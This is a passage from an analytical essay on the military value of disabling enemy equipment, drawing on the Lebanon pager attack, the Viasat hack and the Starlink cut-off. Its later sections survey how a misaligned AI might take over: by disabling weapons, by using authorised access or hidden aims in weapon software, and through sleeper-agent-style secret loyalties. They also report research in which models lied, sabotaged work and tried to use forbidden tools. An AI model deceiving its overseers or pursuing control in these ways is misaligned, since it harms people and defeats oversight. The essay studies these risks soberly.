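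Hezbollah had not fully recovered, though. Naharnet's *How Hezbollah marked second anniversary of Nasrallah's killing* (2026) describes the group as defiant but weakened by two wars. In Ynet's *בחיזבאללה מציינים שנתיים לחיסול נסראללה* ("Hezbollah marks two years since Nasrallah's killing"), a member of Hezbollah's political council called September 2024 a decisive turning point and said the group was no longer what it had been. He had good reason to play down the damage, which makes his admission more credible, but it covers the whole month and not just the pagers.

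The exploding pagers' most lasting direct effect was the injuries to the people who carried them. PBS reports that survivors were living with missing eyes and fingers ten months after the explosions. Hezbollah could buy new pagers but could not undo these injuries. An implant that only switched the pagers off would have caused a few days of confusion and left their owners able to fight.

### Viasat's modems on the day of the invasion

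On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. From there they sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, so the modems could no longer connect. The hackers didn't need to plant anything in the modems beforehand, because the modems already accepted commands from that network. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia.

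Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although the turbines kept generating electricity. Viasat stabilised the network within days but took much longer to reconnect every customer. By the end of March it had shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems to distributors.

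The attack's effect on the fighting is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns statements by Viktor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official. In March 2022, he said the attack had caused a huge loss of communications at the very start of the war. That September, he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. The second statement is more specific, but a government at war has reasons not to tell its enemy how well an attack worked.

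Russia timed the outage well and had a large invasion force ready to exploit any breakdown in Ukrainian command, but it failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within about six weeks. The invasion failed for many other reasons, so its failure doesn't prove that the outage was useless. But if Ukrainian units could still telephone one another, losing the modems would have given Russia little advantage. Within days, Ukraine began to receive Starlink terminals, which replaced some of what it had lost.

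### The Starlink cut-off

Four years later, Russian troops were using Starlink too, with terminals obtained through other countries. Ukraine's defence minister asked SpaceX to stop this after Russia began fitting the terminals to attack drones. In early February 2026 the company switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates the change to 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, a report by the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives 5 February.

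SpaceX did this by refusing service, which required no implant. Both armies used the same equipment, a problem that an attacker with implants might also face. SpaceX's list of registered terminals solved it fairly well. An adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered their terminals and that the change caused them no serious problems.

The number of terminals Russia lost is uncertain. A Ukrainian volunteer group tricked Russian soldiers by offering to reconnect their dead terminals, and identified 2,425 terminals from the details the soldiers sent. Ukrainian forces then attacked many of those near the front with artillery and drones.

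Several Ukrainian soldiers said Russian assaults decreased. A drone operator near Pokrovsk told the BBC he thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack: "Fewer assaults, fewer enemy drones, fewer everything." A Ukrainian analyst said Russian drone operators could no longer directly control strikes on targets 100 to 250 kilometres from the front. Some Russian units resorted to ordinary radio, which made their plans easier to follow.

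Other soldiers noticed little difference. Russian officers said on state television that the loss had not affected operations, but Russia had long denied that its troops used Starlink. The 50 percent figure is one man's impression from one part of a very long front, so it is better evidence that attacks fell there than of how much they fell along the whole front.

Ukraine reportedly regained 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. A spokesman for the army's southern command disputed reports of a major counter-offensive. He said the more modest aim was to keep Russian troops from establishing themselves in the "grey zone" between the two armies. Russia may therefore not have had firm control of some of this land before Ukraine regained it.

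There are several explanations for the gain besides Starlink:

- Ukraine sent in additional forces, two brigades according to some sources that Wilk and Żochowski (2026), in *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war*, cite.
- Some Ukrainian soldiers pointed to the weather and to planned rotations of troops.
- On 10 February Russia's internet censor began slowing down Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units use to share coordinates and warn one another about drones.

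It is uncertain how much the Telegram slowdown affected the front, although its date makes it a tempting explanation. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, reports that the authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone.

The extra brigades are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Russian forces lost Starlink along the whole front, but Ukraine made its gains mainly in and around eastern Zaporizhzhia, where it had sent reinforcements. Wilk and Żochowski report that in the same week Russian troops pushed the Ukrainians out of more towns north of Pokrovsk and advanced in several other places. If the cut-off alone had been enough, the Russians should have struggled everywhere. The cut-off probably helped the brigades, but nobody can tell from this how well they would have done without it.

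Russian forces began adapting before Ukraine made most of these gains. For several days they relied mainly on older means of communication. By 9 February they had begun mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own satellites and were relying more on networks in which drones and ground stations pass signals to one another. Some units laid cables. Others tried to pay Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals for them, and Ukraine's security service treated registering one for the Russians as treason.

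These substitutes were not as good. Russia's satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Ukrainian military intelligence published what it said was an intercepted complaint from a Russian soldier about the new terminals. Kolomychenko expected the loss to cause inconvenience and inefficiency, "but not the collapse of command systems". A former Ukrainian intelligence officer estimated that Ukraine had about two months to take advantage of the loss. Even the drone operator who reported the large fall in attacks was sure that the Russians would adapt.

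SpaceX has one advantage over an attacker with exploding pagers, which work only once. It can cut off a Starlink terminal, restore service and cut it off again whenever it likes. Russian commanders who went back to Starlink would have to allow for losing it in the middle of an attack.

### Iran's claim about foreign routers

In April 2026 Iranian state media alleged that network equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and MikroTik had failed during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. State media said that devices had restarted or gone offline at the hour of an attack on Isfahan, although Iran had already disconnected itself from the global internet, and called this a sign of "deep sabotage".

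Nobody has independently verified the claim. The reports suggested that hidden firmware had responded to either a satellite signal or a preset time. But an ordinary router has no satellite receiver, so it would need an extra radio or help from another device to detect the signal. A time set at the factory would have been of little use, because nobody there could have known when the attack would come. Someone would have had to set the time later through a command channel.

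There are more ordinary explanations. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, confirmed on 2 March that American cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks before the first strikes. Disconnecting a country from the global internet does not remove an intruder already inside its domestic network. All four makes of equipment have also had known security problems that an intruder might use. In 2015, for example, Juniper found unauthorised code in its own firewalls that could let attackers in. Bombing can also cut the power, and routers restart when it comes back.

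Iran could make its case much stronger by letting outsiders examine the firmware of the failed devices, as the Polish repair company did with the Newag trains. China's national computer virus centre endorsed the allegations, but it has often accused the United States of hacking and is not neutral. For now the claim is weak evidence of implants. Even if it were true, the failures would be one-time sabotage by two countries whose aircraft were already attacking, and would not show that anyone had taken control of the routers.

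### Why the gains differed

| | Lebanon, 2024 | Viasat, 2022 | Starlink, 2026 | Iran, 2026 (unverified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was disabled | Pagers, radios and the people carrying them | Satellite modems | Russian troops' satellite terminals | Network equipment |
| How many | About 5,000 pagers and hundreds of radios in use | Several thousand in Ukraine, tens of thousands elsewhere | At least 2,425 | Not stated |
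| How long the disruption lasted | Days for communications, permanent for many of the injured | Days for the network, weeks for some customers | Several days before substitutes arrived in bulk | Not stated |
| What the attacking side did next | Bombed thousands of targets and invaded | Invaded | Counterattacked with extra forces | Continued its air strikes |
| Recovery | Fought another war 18 months later | Landlines, replacement modems and Starlink | Radio, cables and Russian satellites | Not known |

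Israel gained the most and had prepared the most for the days after the attack. It had a list of targets, aircraft ready to hit them and an army moving towards the border. Ukraine gained a modest amount of ground where it had brought in fresh troops. Both cases fit Gartzke's argument that temporary disruption benefits an attacker only when force follows it.

The 2022 Viasat outage complicates this. Russia had far more troops ready than Ukraine did in 2026, but it seems to have gained little, most likely because Ukraine's army had other ways to communicate. An attacker therefore needs forces standing by and must also disable equipment that the enemy cannot quickly do without.

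Just after the pager attack, The Spokesman-Review reported that Assaf Orion, a retired Israeli general, called it brilliant intelligence work but questioned how it would serve Israel's aims in Lebanon. Those aims were to stop Hezbollah's rockets and let displaced Israelis go home. Exploding pagers could do neither by themselves, and if Israel had stopped on 18 September, Hezbollah would still have had its rockets and its leader.

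All of these cases involve communications equipment, so they are only indirect evidence about disabling weapons. An army that loses its radios is slower and more confused but can still shoot. It can also use landlines instead, whereas guns and drones have no such simple substitute, so disabling weapons would probably give the attacker a longer opportunity.

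## An AI as the attacker, and weapons that carry AI

Israel, Russia and Ukraine each had an army that could take advantage of an outage, but a hostile AI might not have one. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, have asked whether such a system could overpower people. Several of their answers involve disabling or taking over weapons.

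There is a good case that implants would not help an AI attacker much. If an AI without forces of its own disabled every modern weapon, people would still have rifles and other weapons without electronics, and they would still control the power stations and data centres that the AI runs on. The AI would therefore have to command weapons rather than just disable them, and it would need more than half of them if the rest still worked. That would take interactive implants in many types of equipment, but most of this equipment contains chips that people designed and made before any AI could have tampered with them. The AI could try to use repairs or software updates instead, but even then a tank that needs a crew would be little use to it.

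People who disagree about the overall danger support parts of this argument. Gartzke thought that disruption mostly helps attackers who are already strong. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the danger very seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might seize a state, but they accept that the military systems of early 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

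The argument has a gap even for old equipment, because an AI could take over an implant that somebody else had left in it. VulnCheck received reports from hundreds of routers in a similar way, by registering an unused address. But nobody has confirmed such implants in weapons.

### How much a hostile AI would need

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of extinction risk from AI in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction without all four of these things:

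- an objective to cause it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

An implant that disables weapons supplies none of these. An interactive one might supply part of the second, but it would not help the AI run power stations after society collapsed. The team also concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, so even an AI with complete control of them probably could not cause extinction that way.

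Extinction is much harder to achieve than defeat, however. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI already in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. It could also take as long as it liked. This is a reasonable answer to RAND's claim about extinction, but it assumes the AI has control, which the sceptic doubts it could get. Command also matters more in this scenario, because people are unlikely to obey such orders unless somebody can enforce them.

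RAND has also studied smaller attacks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise was about how the government should respond, so it is not evidence about whether such an attack would succeed.

### When disabling weapons would be enough

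The sceptical argument assumes that the AI fights alone. Holden Karnofsky disputes this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022. Karnofsky supposes that training a human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing power used for training could then pay for

10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

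or about 300 million years of work, which is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. These copies could earn money, recruit human allies with promises or threats, and get factories to build robots and military equipment. They might also infiltrate the world's computers until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". The essay presents disabling and controlling as alternatives. For an AI with forces of its own they may well be, since it could defeat a disarmed opponent as a state would.

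A lot depends on where the attacking forces come from. Davidson and colleagues imagine an AI company whose automated factories produce an army of small drones when the government tries to break the company up. Raising a private army has always taken so many people and so much time that somebody would notice. They think AI could build one faster and without employees who might talk. A RAND working paper from April 2025 covers robots that people already own. According to The Sociable, it describes humanoid robots attacking people in homes and public places, and recommends keeping service robots out of military command centres. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and a secret army would still need a great deal of material and electricity.

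The attacking force might not have to be large. Davidson and colleagues point out that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the army stood aside. An attacker who could disable the units most likely to resist might get much the same result without needing them to stand aside. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally, lists paralysing the defence before it can mobilise as one route to a coup.

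Disabling weapons may not help an openly hostile AI much. Soldiers stay out of coups because they fear bloodshed, think the plotters are popular, or don't know what is happening until it is over. Confusion would help an AI as much as anyone, but few soldiers would stand aside because they thought a hostile AI was popular. Disabling weapons therefore looks more useful to people who use AI to seize power, the threat that Davidson and colleagues mainly fear. They add that if the AI were secretly misaligned, it might later take power from the people it had helped.

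An AI with some other means of mass harm would not need to hold territory. Vermeer's team thought engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. For such an AI, disabling weapons would only have to stop people from striking back.

### An AI with authorised access

An AI needs no implant if the military has already connected it to the weapons. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, compare AI models to employees with security clearances, who can do harm with access their employer gave them. In research settings, models have sabotaged work, lied and secretly tried to use tools that were off limits. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way in real use.

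Authorised access would give an AI the same advantages that the operators' software gave the intruders in Ukraine's power grid. An AI might also be able to use 10,000 hijacked drones well without the large staff that a human attacker would need. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that no human commander could give direct orders to each of 10,000 soldiers, whereas robots could coordinate their behaviour perfectly.

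The US military has already given AI a lot of access, mostly to information. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on classified Pentagon networks. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service, has had more than 1.3 million users, and the AI agents they create may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Much of this use is routine office work, so the number of users is weak evidence of AI control over weapons. The NSA reportedly uses AI to look for security holes.

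AI is also used in targeting, which is closer to the fighting. *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries*, an article on the military news site SOFREP, says that the Maven Smart System reportedly processed 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of American strikes on Iran in February 2026, or one every 86 seconds. That pace suggests that officers depended heavily on the software, though it doesn't prove that anyone approved targets without checking them, because many people can check targets at the same time.

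An AI in that position can mislead officers without being able to fire anything, much as false location data misleads a drone's autopilot. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell all those officers at the same time that the army supports the plotters. The people with authority over weapons might then stand aside.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that military pressure during war makes speed and autonomy look more valuable, so leaders may become more willing to let AI issue commands. This is believable because armies adopt new equipment quickly when they are losing.

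AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical. It cites a US defence law for fiscal year 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch. The article concedes that governments could change or ignore such rules, but argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. The rules it cites do not cover drones or ordinary missiles, and a human in the loop still has to rely on what the system displays. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows perfect authentication records while its internal processes favour a launch. An official who saw only those records would have no obvious reason to object.

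### Weapons that an AI helps to design

The point about old equipment weakens as armies replace that equipment. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems used to design weapons could deliberately build the same flaw into many weapons, which an attacker could exploit later. They think this matters most if inspectors examine the finished weapons more closely than they examine the AI that designed them. The Bochum researchers' method of checking chips would not detect such a flaw, because the chip would match its plans.

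How soon this could matter depends on how long weapons last. If an army replaces an equal share of a fleet each year, half the fleet is new after half of one weapon's service life. That is 15 years for fighter jets that last 30 years, and six months for drones that an army uses up within a year. Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* cites an estimate that drones have caused 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so the slow replacement of tanks and jets is only partly reassuring.

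Davidson and colleagues recommend using AI from several independent developers to design military systems. This should help, as long as the developers really are independent. But if one company's AI were far better than the rest, competing arms makers might all use it, and then buying from different arms makers would not protect the army.

### A hidden aim inside the weapon

A hidden function in a weapon with onboard AI may not need a command channel. If the weapon's software can already recognise objects, choose one and steer towards it, the attacker doesn't have to arrange feedback or find a path to the controls. A hidden goal in that software could turn the weapon on its owner even under complete jamming. The trigger could be something in view of the weapon's camera, like the small square in the HAMLOCK experiment.

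Such an aim partly resembles both kinds of implant. The attacker fixes it in advance, as with a one-shot implant, but the weapon's software works out how to pursue it. A drone with the hidden aim of destroying its owner's fuel trucks could find trucks that did not exist when the drone was built. But the attacker could not tell the drone to spare the trucks or attack radars instead, so this is not interactive control.

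Being unable to revise the aim is a serious disadvantage. The attacker might make peace with the drone's owner, or capture the fuel trucks and want to keep them. Coordination is also difficult, because weapons that receive no messages need a shared cue to act together. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 0.1 percent chance per year of mistaking something else for the cue. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one drone gives the plan away within a year is

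1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

During a battle, a drone that attacks its owner is about as useful to the attacker as one the attacker commands, at least until its battery or ammunition runs out. It is much less useful after the battle, because nobody could send it to guard a bridge or stop it from attacking people who had surrendered.

Davidson and colleagues describe a different threat, a military AI with secret loyalties. It would follow orders from someone outside the chain of command, who could tell it to carry out a coup at any time. That is interactive control, and blocking the orders would stop it. As evidence that secret loyalties are possible, they cite experiments with "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Those experiments used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about the smaller, more specialised software that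 a drone might carry.

An AI can also acquire an aim that nobody intended, without an implant. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives two invented examples. A surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys, and a system meant to use noise measurements to reduce gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. If an army's own engineers can't reliably give a weapon the aim they want, an attacker may also end up with a slightly different aim from the one they wanted. If such a weapon attacked its own side, investigators might struggle to tell sabotage from bad training.

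### How much autonomy weapons had by late 2026

Luisa Rodriguez writes in her introduction to the interview with Scharre that current military drones are largely remote-controlled, and that he expects it to take decades for machines to replace human thinking in war. But Scharre thinks competition could push armies to hand over control, and he expects AI to change cyberwarfare fastest because fuel and transport don't slow it down.

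The Pentagon wants to move faster than that. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Each armed service will set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. At the start of December 2026 it had no permanent commander, and Congress had not passed the legislation it needs.

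Military spending on AI is also rising, though it seems unclear by how much. The Belfer Center (2025) cites estimates that it doubled worldwide to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. SOFREP forecasts a defence AI market of $22.75 billion in 2029, though the two forecasts may measure different things.

Some limits on military AI have come from its suppliers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Financial Express reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was illegal retaliation. A supplier's refusal can keep its own models out of weapons, but the Pentagon can buy from other companies.

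Remote-controlled drones offer little room for a hidden aim, since a person chooses the target and would see the drone turn away from it.
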